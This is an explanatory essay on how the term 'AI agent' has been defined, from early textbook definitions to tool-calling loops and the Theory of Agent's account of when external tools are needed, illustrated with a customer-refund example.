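# Defining an AI agent as a coordinator of tools, and why the definition matters for evaluation

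## The parts of an AI agent and the early definitions

In artificial intelligence, an agent is roughly a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) traces the word in AI back to a 1973 paper on "actors", computing units that perform a role when prompted, and dates its widespread use to the 1990s. The term now covers a thermostat, a program that has learned to play a game, and a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) that edits files on someone's computer.

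Two studies of "agents" may therefore have no subject in common. Bent gives the example of two papers from the same conference, both with the word in their titles. One connects several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. In the other, agents learn by trial and reward to play hide-and-seek and find treasure. It is hard to think of a test that would suit both systems. Bent complains that the designers of agent benchmarks mostly leave the term undefined and test whatever aspects of it they had in mind, so two benchmarks may not overlap either.

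The meaning of "agent" has not settled since. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) applies the word to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reserves it for systems that act, observe the result and adjust, which excludes single calls to a model and scripts that run the same way every time. AI companies also disagree on the definition. Hongru Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an agent is an entity that coordinates tools to reach a goal. Judging these definitions requires knowing the parts of a present-day agent, all of which appear in a small example.

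### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer of an online shop finds two $40 charges on her card for a single order. She asks the support assistant whether the shop charged her twice, and she wants the extra money back.

The assistant interprets her message with a model, here a large language model. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as taking in text and putting out text, with no memory from one call to the next and no ability to act. The rest of the assistant is the harness, the software that runs the model repeatedly, carries out its tool calls, and manages what goes into its input and what is kept between calls. Some authors call this the scaffold.

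The harness first sends the model the shop's instructions, the customer's message and a list of external tools. An external tool is anything outside the model that it can call, such as a search engine, a terminal, an order database or another model. The model outputs a request in a fixed format that names the order-lookup tool and the order number. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. The second request fetches the payment history, which shows two charges of $40 eleven seconds apart. The third fetches the shop's refund policy, under which the shop refunds a duplicate charge to the original card. The fourth refunds $40 through the payment system. The model's next output is a reply to the customer with no tool request, and the harness sends it and stops.

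When an agent refunds money, the model produces a line of text requesting the refund, and the harness issues it. The harness can also block the request, as in a run described in *LedgerAgent* (2026). Lookups had established that the customer paid for a delivered order with a gift card, but the model proposed a refund to the customer's Mastercard. A check in the harness compared that destination with the recorded payment history and blocked the call before it ran. The customer then accepted a refund to the gift card, and the second attempt went through.

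The first three calls in the shop example are read-only because they retrieve information and change nothing outside the system. The fourth is a state-changing call because it changes the shop's accounts. A needless lookup wastes a second or two, but a needless refund, or a correct refund issued twice, costs the shop $40. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to tell a customer that she had earned 155 loyalty points and leave her balance at 155. It gave the right figure but also ran the checkout a second time, which left her balance at 310.

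Software makers have built the distinction into their tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's supplier label it as read-only, destructive, or safe to repeat with the same inputs. An application might then run a read-only tool without asking, but have the user confirm before it runs a destructive one. If a tool has no label, the application should assume that it changes things, perhaps destructively. The labels are only hints, though, and a dishonest supplier could mark a file-deleting tool as read-only.

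Real customer-service runs mix read and write calls. In a set of difficult cases in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), the system averaged 9.5 tool calls, including 2.25 reads and 2.13 writes, with other calls counted in a generic category. In the cases that relied on retrieval, the reads came first and established the user, the order or the payment. All the dangers the study lists involve writes: acting on the wrong object, acting on too much or too little, or making linked changes in the wrong order.

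An agent's trajectory is the full record of one run, including every step of reasoning, tool call and result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. The refund trajectory may well end with a message that the money is on its way, but one has to check the payment system to find out whether it holds a matching refund. The guide also points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating a model and a harness working together.

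### Three early definitions

Researchers first tried to define the word "agent" before any of this machinery existed. The best-known attempt is in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. In a later edition, the chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as "perceiving its environment through sensors and ...". A person's sensors and actuators include eyes and hands, and a robot's include cameras and motors. A software agent takes in keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by writing to the screen, files or the network.

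The chapter then defines the agent's behaviour mathematically as a function *f*: *P*\* → *A*, where *P*\* is the set of all possible sequences of percepts and *A* is the set of the agent's actions. A percept is whatever the agent takes in at one moment. The running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. This rule is a complete agent function because it specifies an action for every possible sequence of percepts.

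Russell and Norvig wanted principles for building agents that do well, and the bare definition of an agent hardly matters for that purpose. They focus on the *rational* agent, which picks whichever action it can expect to score best on the designer's performance measure, given its percepts so far and its built-in knowledge. On this account, goals are not part of the definition of an agent and matter only when someone evaluates how well it does.

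This is one reason the definition covers almost everything. Franklin and Graesser (1996) found another in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, which is that the definition doesn't specify what counts as "environment", "sensing" or "acting". If the environment is whatever supplies the input and receives the output, then reading input is sensing, printing output is acting, and every program is an agent. The words *can view* broaden the definition further, since they require only that it be possible to view something as perceiving.

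Russell and Norvig write that one could regard a pocket calculator as an agent that perceives "2 + 2 =" and chooses to display "4", but that this would not help anyone understand calculators. They meant the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic (2009) take the definition more literally in *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents*, and their catalogue of agents includes microorganisms, the ego of psychoanalysis and the head of a Turing machine (the part of that imaginary computer that reads and writes its tape). David Poole and Alan Mackworth define an agent even more loosely, as anything that acts in an environment, and the first edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, lists a worm, the wind, gravity and a lamp as examples.

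In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) had a different task, which was to survey a young and crowded research area and say what its members were all working on. They thought disagreement over terms hardly matters if people are building useful things. But they worried that without some discussion "agent" might become a "noise" term, one that people use and misuse until it confuses the whole field.

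They answered by separating two usages. Under the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties. Autonomy means it operates without direct intervention by people and has some control over its own actions. Social ability means it exchanges messages with other agents, possibly including humans. Reactivity means it perceives its environment and responds in time, and pro-activeness means it also takes the initiative in pursuing goals. The refund assistant fairly clearly has the first three. It does nothing until a customer writes, so it has the fourth only if choosing the next lookup counts as initiative.

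Wooldridge and Jennings call an agent autonomous if it acts without a person's input or approval, which is also what regulators now mean by the word. Russell and Norvig instead use "autonomy" for the degree to which an agent relies on its own percepts and learning rather than its designer's prior knowledge. A system that issues refunds overnight without supervision, following rules a programmer wrote, is autonomous in the first sense but barely so in the second.

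The strong notion adds mental terms to the definition. Wooldridge and Jennings report that some researchers use "agent" to mean a system that they describe or build in terms of knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. But anything can be described this way. Wooldridge and Jennings cite the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which one can consistently treat as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want current. Nothing observable contradicts this description, but it "does not buy us anything", in Shoham's phrase, because we already know how a switch works and can describe it more simply. Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent is a system whose *simplest* consistent description needs the mental terms. This excludes the switch, but what counts as simplest depends partly on how much the observer understands, so a system could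 stop being an agent because somebody worked out its mechanism.

Their survey also quotes a 1994 account of the "softbot", or software robot, that is rather close to the refund example. A softbot issues commands to a computer. Commands that move or compress files are its effectors, since they are meant to change the external state, while commands that list files or report the current directory are its sensors. This is the same distinction as the one between state-changing and read-only calls, made thirty years before language models had tools.

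Franklin and Graesser wrote their paper because colleagues kept asking how agents differed from ordinary programs. They reviewed ten published definitions and suspected that each was based on the examples its author had in mind. They tested several of the definitions on a payroll program and often could not tell whether the wording excluded it. They proposed that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, and that it senses and acts on that environment over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later.

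The payroll program fails two of these conditions. The payslips it prints do not normally affect the data it will read next month, and it runs once and then stops until somebody calls it again. A spell checker that a writer starts by hand fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects text as the writer types might pass. So neither the task nor the machine alone determines whether something is an agent. A robot whose only sensors are cameras, for example, is an agent in a lit room but not in a dark one.

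The requirement that an agent have its "own agenda" is weaker than it sounds, because Franklin and Graesser accept goals that a designer has built in, so a thermostat qualifies. They acknowledge this, and also that their class of agents is too large to be of much use until one adds further conditions such as learning, planning or communication. The lasting part of their proposal is the feedback condition. Thirty years later, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* relies on much the same idea when it treats a closed loop with the environment as the defining feature of an agent.

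### What a definition is for

People may define "agent" to mark out a field of study, explain behaviour, or decide what to test or regulate. Much of the disagreement over the word comes from judging a definition written for one of these purposes by the standards of another.

A broad definition of an agent does little harm when it is used to mark out a field, and the breadth may be useful. Russell and Norvig's definition covers robots, software and people with one mathematical description, so it would be odd to object that it also covers a calculator. When the description is meant to explain something, it should tell us more than a plain account of the mechanism would, and describing Shoham's light switch as an agent does not. Poole and Mackworth reason similarly when they treat an agent's having purposes as a modelling assumption. A drug-sniffing dog is worth modelling as wanting something,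 but a dog that is merely part of the scenery may not be.

Testers and regulators need a more precise definition, because other people have to follow it. NIST, the US standards agency, published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* in January 2026. It describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools, and it limits the inquiry to systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves. It excludes chatbots and document-retrieval systems that are not set up to act autonomously. The refund assistant is in scope because of its fourth call, and the three lookups alone would not have qualified it. The UK's data protection regulator draws a similar line in Malcolm's *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026), which contrasts chatbots that mainly respond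 to prompts with agents that act on someone's behalf.

The European Union's AI Act does not define an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) interprets this omission as deliberate, because the Act regulates "AI systems" in terms broad enough to include agents and so does not have to be revised for each new design. A business may make finer distinctions than any of these approaches. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) describes a hypothetical retailer that would let an outside agent check an order's status but would want to assess separately any feature that lets the agent request a refund.

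A definition that suits one purpose can be too broad or too narrow for another. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reproduces a standard in which an AI agent is an automated entity that "senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals". This works in a glossary, but it is broad enough to cover thermostats, so a statute that used it would need to explain why they are exempt. NIST's wording is narrower. It suits an inquiry into security, but using it to define a research field would exclude most of what people called agents before generative models.

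### Seven test systems

The newer definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same cases. These seven cases differ in whether they include a language model, whether the model has tools, whether those tools change anything, and who or what decides the order of the steps.

- A thermostat, which senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off.
- A game-playing policy with frozen weights. A policy is a rule that maps each situation to a move. Here it is a neural network that learned by playing, and its designers have since stopped the learning.
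- A chatbot without tools, which answers from its training and from the conversation so far.
- A chatbot that can only search the web. It decides when to search and what for, and all its calls are read-only.
- A fixed retrieve-then-answer workflow. A workflow is a system in which the programmer, not the model, has fixed the order of the steps. This one always searches a set of documents, hands what it finds to a model and returns the model's answer.
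- A coding agent with a terminal, which reads and edits files, runs commands and sees the results before its next step. Many of its calls change state.
- A model that directs other models. It splits up a task, hands out the pieces and assembles what comes back, so that its external tools are models too.

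## The agent as a model that runs tools in a loop

Most professional agent developers define an agent by the loop in the refund example, in which the harness runs the model's tool calls until the model stops making them.

### Four wordings

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers first published in December 2024, separates agents from workflows. In a workflow, code written in advance fixes the path through the large language models (LLMs) and tools, while in an agent, "LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The guide also describes agents more plainly as typically just LLMs "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". Anthropic's definition therefore requires tools, results that return to the model, and a model that decides what to do next.

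LangChain, which makes software for building agents, defines them more broadly. Its current definition, given in *What is an AI agent?* (Ou, 2026), covers any system in which a large language model determines the control flow, meaning the order in which a program's steps run. The definition doesn't require a loop, or even a tool. For example, a model might read each customer's message and pass it to one of three fixed scripts, for refunds, deliveries or repairs. Ou puts such a router at the low end of a range of agents, while Anthropic lists routing among workflows.

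An LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", according to Simon Willison's *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025). Willison, a programmer and blogger, had gathered 211 definitions from people on Twitter before he settled on this one. He uses "goal" to mean that the loop has a stopping condition. The goal can come from a user or from another model. He doesn't list memory as a separate requirement because the model receives its earlier calls and their results on each pass through the loop. A few months earlier, at a developer conference, he had heard a shorter version from Hannah Moran of Anthropic: "Agents are models using tools in a loop".

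OpenAI has the loosest wording. *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which is arguably broad enough to include household appliances. The guide adds that an agent uses a model to manage the steps and recognise when they are complete, and that it selects among tools as it goes. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* instead says that an agent can "plan, decide, and act independently to achieve a goal" within limits that people set. Willison calls OpenAI the biggest single source of confusion about the word that he knows of.

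Harrison Chase of LangChain also finds OpenAI's sentence vague and prefers Anthropic's, but he concludes in *How to think about agent frameworks* (2025) that both companies basically mean the same loop. Their technical pages support this. OpenAI's guide describes a run that continues until the model replies without a tool call or meets another exit condition. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same cycle in its coding assistant, Copilot. Bent worries that the companies' differing definitions will confuse the public and even policymakers. That seems fair, since the agreement is in the code, which few people outside the field will ever look at.

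### The loop, line by line

Stripped of error handling, the program looks like this:

```
1   history = instructions + tool descriptions + user's message
2   repeat up to max_turns times:
3       output = model(history)
4       append output to history
5       if output contains no tool call:
6           return output
7       for each tool call in output:
8           result = run(tool call)
9           append result to history
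10  return "stopped at the turn limit"
```

Line 1 assembles the model's first input. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, this input includes the list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the current directory (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

Lines 3 and 4 call the model and record its output. The model keeps nothing between calls, so Codex sends the whole history every time, and each new input begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

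Lines 5 and 6 end the loop when the model's output contains no tool call. The program doesn't check whether the customer got her $40 back.

Lines 7 to 9 run the calls and add the results to the history. If the harness blocks a call, the model receives the refusal as the result. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the model then typically tries something else or reports that it can't proceed. Anthropic's software may run several read-only calls at once, but it runs state-changing calls one at a time to avoid conflicts.

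The limit in line 2, with the message in line 10, is a backstop. Anthropic's software doesn't limit turns or spending unless the developer sets a limit. Its documentation describes a run in which the model is told to fix some failing tests. In the first turn the model runs the tests, and three fail. In the second it reads two files. In the third it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. Its fourth output is a short report with no tool call. A limit of two turns would have stopped the run before the edit.

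Builders don't quite agree on which part of this is the agent. In Moran's sentence it is the model, while in Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* (2026) it is the harness, the software that calls the model and runs the tools.

### The same refund as a workflow

The refund assistant in the first example was a loop. A programmer could also have written it like this:

```
order    = look_up_order(message)
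payments = fetch_payments(order)
policy   = fetch_refund_policy()
answer   = model("Did we charge her twice?", message, payments, policy)
if answer is "yes":
    refund(order, $40)
return model("Write a reply to the customer", message, answer)
```

For the customer in that example, this program makes the same four tool calls in the same sequence as the loop did, so nobody could distinguish the two systems from the list of calls. They differ in how the sequence was set. In the workflow, the programmer decided months earlier to fetch the payment history after the order and the policy after that. In the loop, the model generated the request for the payment history after receiving the order, and it could have generated a different request.

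Suppose the second $40 belongs to a different order. The workflow has no step for looking up another order, so the model has to answer yes or no from the documents it was given. The model in the loop can request the second order, find that the customer bought two things at the same price, and explain this without refunding anything. But it can also issue a refund without fetching the policy, which the workflow can't do. Anthropic recommends workflows where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can foresee the number of steps. Agents cost more to run, and their errors may compound.

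The line between workflows and agents isn't perfectly sharp. In the workflow above, the model's "yes" decides whether the refund runs, so by LangChain's definition the model already determines a little of the control flow. Anthropic counts it as a workflow when a central model breaks down a task and hands the pieces to other models, even though the central model decides what the pieces are. OpenAI's guide treats much the same arrangement as a manager agent that uses other agents as tools. According to Chase, nearly all the systems that companies run combine workflows and agents. For those systems, it makes more sense to ask who chose a particular step than whether the whole system is an agent.

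### ReAct and agent models

The loop goes back largely to *ReAct*, by Shunyu Yao and colleagues (2022). Researchers had already prompted models to reason step by step, and had separately used them to choose actions. *ReAct* combined the two by putting a few worked examples into the prompt, in which a written thought, an action and an observation follow one another, and the model continued the pattern. For example, one question asked what device, apart from the Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote was originally designed for. The model searched Wikipedia for the remote and read that Apple designed it for a media program called Front Row. It needed that result to know what to search for next, and after searching for Front Row it found the answer, the keyboard's function keys.

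*Agent Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model prompted this way as passive, because the prompt controls the switching between thought and action. The paper calls ReAct an "agentic workflow", which is confusing because the model picks each action, making ReAct an agent by Anthropic's test. The paper instead proposes training a reasoning model until tool calls are part of how it reasons, and calls the result an agent model.

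Formally, the model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing the next one, *x*ₙ₊₁, from a probability distribution

*π*( · | *s*₀, *c*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

where *s*₀ is the starting state of the environment, *c* is the task, and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ is everything in the run so far. Some tokens are special markers that open a stretch of reasoning, a tool call or the final answer. Deciding to search is therefore the same kind of event as choosing the next word. After opening a tool call, the model generates the name of a tool *τ* and its parameters *p*. The tool returns *o* = *τ*(*p*), which joins the sequence before the model continues. The run ends with an answer, and the software forces one if the model reaches a limit on calls or length.

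Zhang and colleagues drew their training data from 20,000 questions that need several steps of reasoning, with a Wikipedia search as the only tool. They generated reasoning without searches for half of the questions, so that the model could still answer unaided, and reasoning with searches for the other half. To teach the model when to search, they took points where an attempt had gone wrong and compared a continuation that searched and succeeded with one that didn't search and failed. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, first on search results that the model made up itself, which takes fewer resources, and afterwards on real ones. The trained models completed significantly more tasks than ReAct-style prompting did, especially tasks with many steps. These were small models with a single tool, so the result may not carry over to an agent that edits files or moves money.

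This kind of training moves the decision about when to act from the prompt and harness into the model. In the pseudocode, only line 3 changes. Chase cites OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, as an example of a simple loop around a model trained for its task.

### What speaks for the definition

A developer can tell whether a program is an agent in this sense by reading its code. The program is an agent if the model's output determines the next step and the result of that step goes back to the model, and it is a workflow at any point where a line of code determines the next step. This definition doesn't depend on whether the system believes or wants anything, so Shoham's cooperative light switch is not a counterexample.

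The definition also keeps some arguments about progress from becoming arguments about what "agent" means. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that working agents were about a decade away. As Willison pointed out, Karpathy had in mind something like an employee or an intern that would remember what people told it. Coding agents that ran tools in a loop already existed.

People outside a company usually can't read its code, though, so they have to use a substitute. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, and it samples 998,481 tool calls from customers' systems. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The paper describes its definition as compatible with Willison's, but it leaves out the loop because Anthropic can't reliably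 link one request from a customer's system to the next. A fixed workflow that used the model for a single tool call would therefore also have counted as an agent.

### Chatbots, needless calls and goals

One objection is that the definition now admits most ordinary chatbots. OpenAI's guide excludes "simple chatbots" because the model doesn't control the steps, but this exclusion applies to fewer and fewer products. By mid-2025, as Willison observed, the companies that sell language models were converging on a standard set of tools, including web search and code execution. A chatbot that decides when to search, reads the results and searches again is running tools in a loop. OpenAI's own sample code starts an "agent" by asking it for the capital of the USA, which a model can answer in one pass without a tool.

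Builders can reply that "chatbot" describes an interface and "agent" a mechanism, so one product can be both. That distinction works for engineers, since a chatbot with search does need turn limits and a record of its calls. It is less useful to regulators, who probably don't want the same rule for a search assistant and a system that issues refunds. NIST avoided this problem by adding a condition about persistent changes, which a model can fail to meet even if it runs tools in a loop.

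The definition also doesn't consider whether a tool call was needed. A model that searches the web for the sum of two and two is as much an agent as one that looks up a payment it couldn't have known about. Builders would leave this to testing, much as Russell and Norvig kept good performance out of their definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a benchmark, MultiCAT-Bench, that marks a response as correct if the task required no tool call and the model made none. It also describes a Tool Dexterity Index, which gives +1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for overlooking a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. A refund assistant that made the best use of a tool at all four opportunities would score 1. If it misused a tool at one of them, it would score (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

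This reply works as long as we know which tool calls a task requires, and that depends partly on what the model could have worked out without them. The Theory of Agent, by contrast, makes that question central to its account of what an agent should do.

The objection about goals is harder to answer. If "to achieve a goal" means only that the loop stops, many loops that stop well short of the goal would count as achieving it. Bolin notes that the last message of a Codex run may be a question for the user. Anthropic's software labels a run a "success" when the model finishes normally, which means it produces an output with no tool call. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, its coding agent most often stopped itself to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of such stops). Another 12% were requests for missing passwords or access.

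Developers can make the stopping condition stricter. Anthropic's software lets them run their own code when the agent finishes, so the shop could check the payment system for exactly one matching refund and start another run if it found none. The word "goal" then has some meaning, but that meaning comes from a check the shop wrote. Whether the system pursues the refund in a stronger sense, for instance by finding another route when the usual one is blocked, remains a question for formal accounts of goals. Builders could also drop the phrase and keep Moran's shorter sentence, which a developer can verify in full from the code.

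## The agent as a coordinator of tools that acquire knowledge

The loop definition leaves open whether a tool call was needed, which is the question the Theory of Agent starts from. *Position* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as something that must decide at every step whether to keep reasoning with what it has or turn to the outside world. Wang and colleagues posted the theory in June 2025 and revised it in January 2026, changing their definition of an agent. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted the revised version as a position paper, meaning one that argues for a view.

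### Reasoning as a tool

Wang and colleagues treat both reasoning and acting as tools for reducing uncertainty about a task, whereas most agent frameworks treat them as separate stages. An internal tool works only on information the model already has, in its trained parameters or in the text it has received. Examples include step-by-step reasoning, reflecting on an earlier answer, and splitting a problem into parts. An external tool lies outside the model and brings in new information or changes something. They call external tools "physical", a category that includes web searches as well as robot arms.

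Suppose the refund assistant has just received the payment history, with its two $40 charges eleven seconds apart. It can now infer that the second charge is probably a duplicate, but before it saw the history, it couldn't have discovered by reasoning alone that there were two charges. Wang and colleagues claim that an agent chooses between reasoning and acting in a single decision, that neither should be the default, and that they differ in where the information comes from.

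### From acquiring knowledge to changing state

In the earlier definition, from Wang's talk slides *Theory of Agent*, an agent coordinates internal and external tools "to acquire knowledge in order to achieve a specific goal". In the January 2026 revision, an agent achieves a goal by coordinating internal tools, which rework existing information, and external tools, which "acquire new information or induce state changes". The revised definition includes knowledge only as one of the things a tool may provide.

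The earlier wording fits the assistant's three lookups but not its fourth call, which issues the refund. By then the assistant already has all the information it needs. One could argue that the call still acquires knowledge, because the payment system confirms that the refund went through, but that reading treats the customer's $40 as a side effect. The earlier wording also left out the ability to make persistent changes, which is the feature that brings a system within the scope of NIST's inquiry.

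The revision fixes the definition but not all of the text around it. An appendix still recommends treating a robot's movements, such as picking up an object, as tool calls that yield knowledge from the environment. The introduction and abstract also use different tests for when an external call is justified. The introduction allows one only if reasoning can't resolve the remaining uncertainty, while the abstract's test is whether the model can complete the task reliably without external interaction. The abstract's test is better because only it justifies the call needed for the refund, where no uncertainty remains but reasoning alone can't move the money.

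*Agents Should Invoke External Tools ONLY When Epistemically Necessary* (2026), the authors' project page, distinguishes internal from external tools even more clearly. An internal tool adds to the model's context without changing the state of the environment. An external tool returns a result that reflects that state, and calling it may also change the state. By this definition, the lookups are read-only external tools and the refund is a state-changing one.

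### The history, the policy and the next tool

The formal version starts with a set of tools *T*, split into internal and external ones:

*T* = *T*ᵢₙₜ ∪ *T*ₑₓₜ

At each step *t* the agent picks a tool *a*ₜ and receives an observation *o*ₜ. Everything so far makes up the history,

*h*ₜ = (*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁)

where *q* is the task. A policy *π* then gives a probability to each possible next tool, and the agent draws one:

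*a*ₜ ~ *π*( · | *h*ₜ)

In the refund example, *q* is the customer's message. The first tool might be an internal one that breaks her question into finding the order, checking the payments and checking the policy. Its observation *o*₁ is the list the model has written. The second tool is the order lookup, and *o*₂ is the order. Later the model might reflect on whether the two charges could belong to different orders before it picks the refund tool.

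This resembles the formula in *Agent Models*, except that the unit is a whole tool rather than a token. Wang and colleagues present *ReAct* as a special case in which all the internal steps between two actions merge into a single "thought".

The formula also suggests a training method. A language model picks up much of its knowledge of the world by learning to predict the next token of a text. Wang and colleagues propose next-tool prediction, in which a model would learn to predict which tool comes next from records of many forms of interaction, including clicks, queries and calls to other software. It would then learn how to find things out, as well as what people have already written down. The obstacle is collecting the data, which Wang thinks only big companies could do at the necessary scale.

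### Two models and three tasks

Wang and colleagues define two sets of tasks. The internal task set *Q*ᵢₙₜ(*m*) contains the tasks that a model *m* can complete reliably by reasoning alone. The world task set contains every task in the environment that is solvable in principle with the right external tools, so it includes the internal set. The knowledge boundary of *m* separates its internal set from the rest of the world set.

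They don't specify what counts as "reliably." In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) run a model on a task ten times without tools and place the task inside the boundary only if all ten answers are right. Here are invented results for two models on three tasks.

| Task | Larger model, correct runs | Smaller model, correct runs |
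|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 4,837 × 692 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| How many seconds apart were this customer's two charges? | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The larger model's internal set contains both the sum and the product, while the smaller model's contains only the sum. To compute the product, the smaller model needs a calculator and the larger one does not, so whether a task needs a tool depends on the model. The question about the charges lies outside both sets, so it needs an external tool whichever of the two models the shop uses. Wang and colleagues extend this reasoning to any fixed population of models by taking the union of their internal sets and looking at what remains outside it.

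Real models differ in the same way. Cheng and colleagues gave 4,000 arithmetic problems to four small models with downloadable weights. By the ten-run test, the share of problems outside the boundary was 14% for Qwen3-8B, 21% for Qwen3-4B, 41% for Llama-3.1-8B and 52% for Llama-3.2-3B. On 817 factual questions, the shares were much closer, at 26% to 31%, but the models did not all fail on the same questions. Llama-3.2-3B failed on slightly fewer factual questions than the larger Llama-3.1-8B, 222 against 228. The boundary is therefore not a single line that moves outward as models get bigger.

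A model in use has no such table. Wang and colleagues suppose that the agent estimates its chance *p* of succeeding without external tools and compares it with a threshold *α*. It continues reasoning if *p* ≥ *α*, and otherwise calls a tool. If the smaller model's estimate for the product is an accurate 0.6, it will multiply unaided at a threshold of 0.5 and be wrong four times in ten, but at a threshold of 0.9 it will call the calculator. Changing the threshold changes the model's behaviour without changing its knowledge boundary.

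### Effort and its minimum

The theory's remaining quantity is epistemic effort, the burden of information that a model must deal with to complete a task. It has an internal part, which the model meets by reasoning, and an external part, which it meets through external tools:

*E*(*q*, *m*) = *E*ᵢₙₜ(*q*, *m*) + *E*ₑₓₜ(*q*, *m*)

Among all the policies by which *m* would succeed at *q*, Wang and colleagues take the smallest total (strictly, the greatest lower bound on the totals) and call it *E*\*(*q*, *m*). Every successful policy then satisfies

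*E*ᵢₙₜ + *E*ₑₓₜ ≥ *E*\*(*q*, *m*)

They read this as a limit on what tools can do. In their view, a tool only changes where the agent resolves the difficulty of a task and doesn't remove it.

The project page shows this as a graph, with internal effort on the horizontal axis and external effort on the vertical axis. For the product, the larger model can be anywhere on a sloping line, from doing all the work itself to passing the numbers straight to a calculator. For the question about the charges, the line stops above the horizontal axis, because the model needs at least one lookup however long it reasons.

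### Planners, policy learners and workflow orchestrators

Wang and colleagues contrast their agent with three more familiar kinds: a planner, which looks for a series of actions that leads to the right result; a policy learner, which adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward; and a workflow orchestrator, which carries out steps in an order fixed in advance. They argue that, in all three, an external call is one action among others, and a needless call carries no penalty as long as the answer is correct. They also want to judge an agent by how it divided the work between reasoning and calls, partly because they expect needless calls to hold back a model's own reasoning.

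The contrast is overdrawn, at least for policy learners. Reinforcement learning already uses a history and a policy, and a designer who wants fewer needless calls can subtract a penalty for each call from the reward. Wang and colleagues recommend work that does this. Planning programs can also minimise time or energy while reaching a goal. The theory seems to be more a view about what to score in the other three kinds of agent than a description of a fourth, and Wang and colleagues say that their criterion complements existing decision theory.

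### Is reasoning really a tool?

We normally call something a tool if we can choose whether to use it, as a carpenter can with a hammer. A language model has no such choice about computing, because it can't answer anything without it. If every step a model takes counts as using a tool, then "coordinates tools" means little more than "does things", and the definition becomes nearly as broad as Russell and Norvig's. The formal version partly supports this worry, because it uses "tool" and "action" interchangeably, and replacing one word with the other changes none of the formulas.

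Some systems provide reasoning steps as tools that the model can call. *CORPGEN* (2026) describes simulated office workers with "cognitive tools" for planning, tracking tasks and reflecting at the end of the day. The agent chooses when to call each one. A planning tool, for instance, requires it to break its objectives down into an explicit plan and task list. These calls appear in the trajectory, so a tester can count how often the agent reflected and see when. An ordinary reasoning model mixes reflection and decomposition in one stretch of text, so the tester has to decide where one tool ends and the next begins.

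For those models, Wang and colleagues would have a stronger case if they relied on the choice between reasoning and acting rather than on the word "tool". The larger model can either multiply 4,837 by 692 itself or send the numbers to a calculator, and both routes give the same answer. A theory of how it should choose therefore addresses a real decision, whatever we call the options. But this gives less support to the definition, since "an entity that chooses between reasoning and acting to achieve a goal" would cover the same cases without calling reasoning a tool.

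### A minimum that holds by definition

The lower bound on effort holds only because the smallest of a set of numbers is never larger than any other member of the set. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it holds "by definition", but they also take it to mean that tools merely shift difficulty from one place to another. If that were so, all the reasoning an agent saves would have to reappear as external effort. The inequality doesn't imply this. One lookup might replace an hour of reasoning, and the total effort could fall a long way before it reached the minimum.

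The sum also adds unlike things. Internal effort might be a number of reasoning tokens and external effort a number of calls, and 300 tokens plus two calls isn't 302 of anything. The project page has the best reply, which is to introduce an exchange rate *β*, the cost of internal effort divided by the cost of external effort. The line of least effort becomes

*β* · *E*ᵢₙₜ + *E*ₑₓₜ = *E*\*

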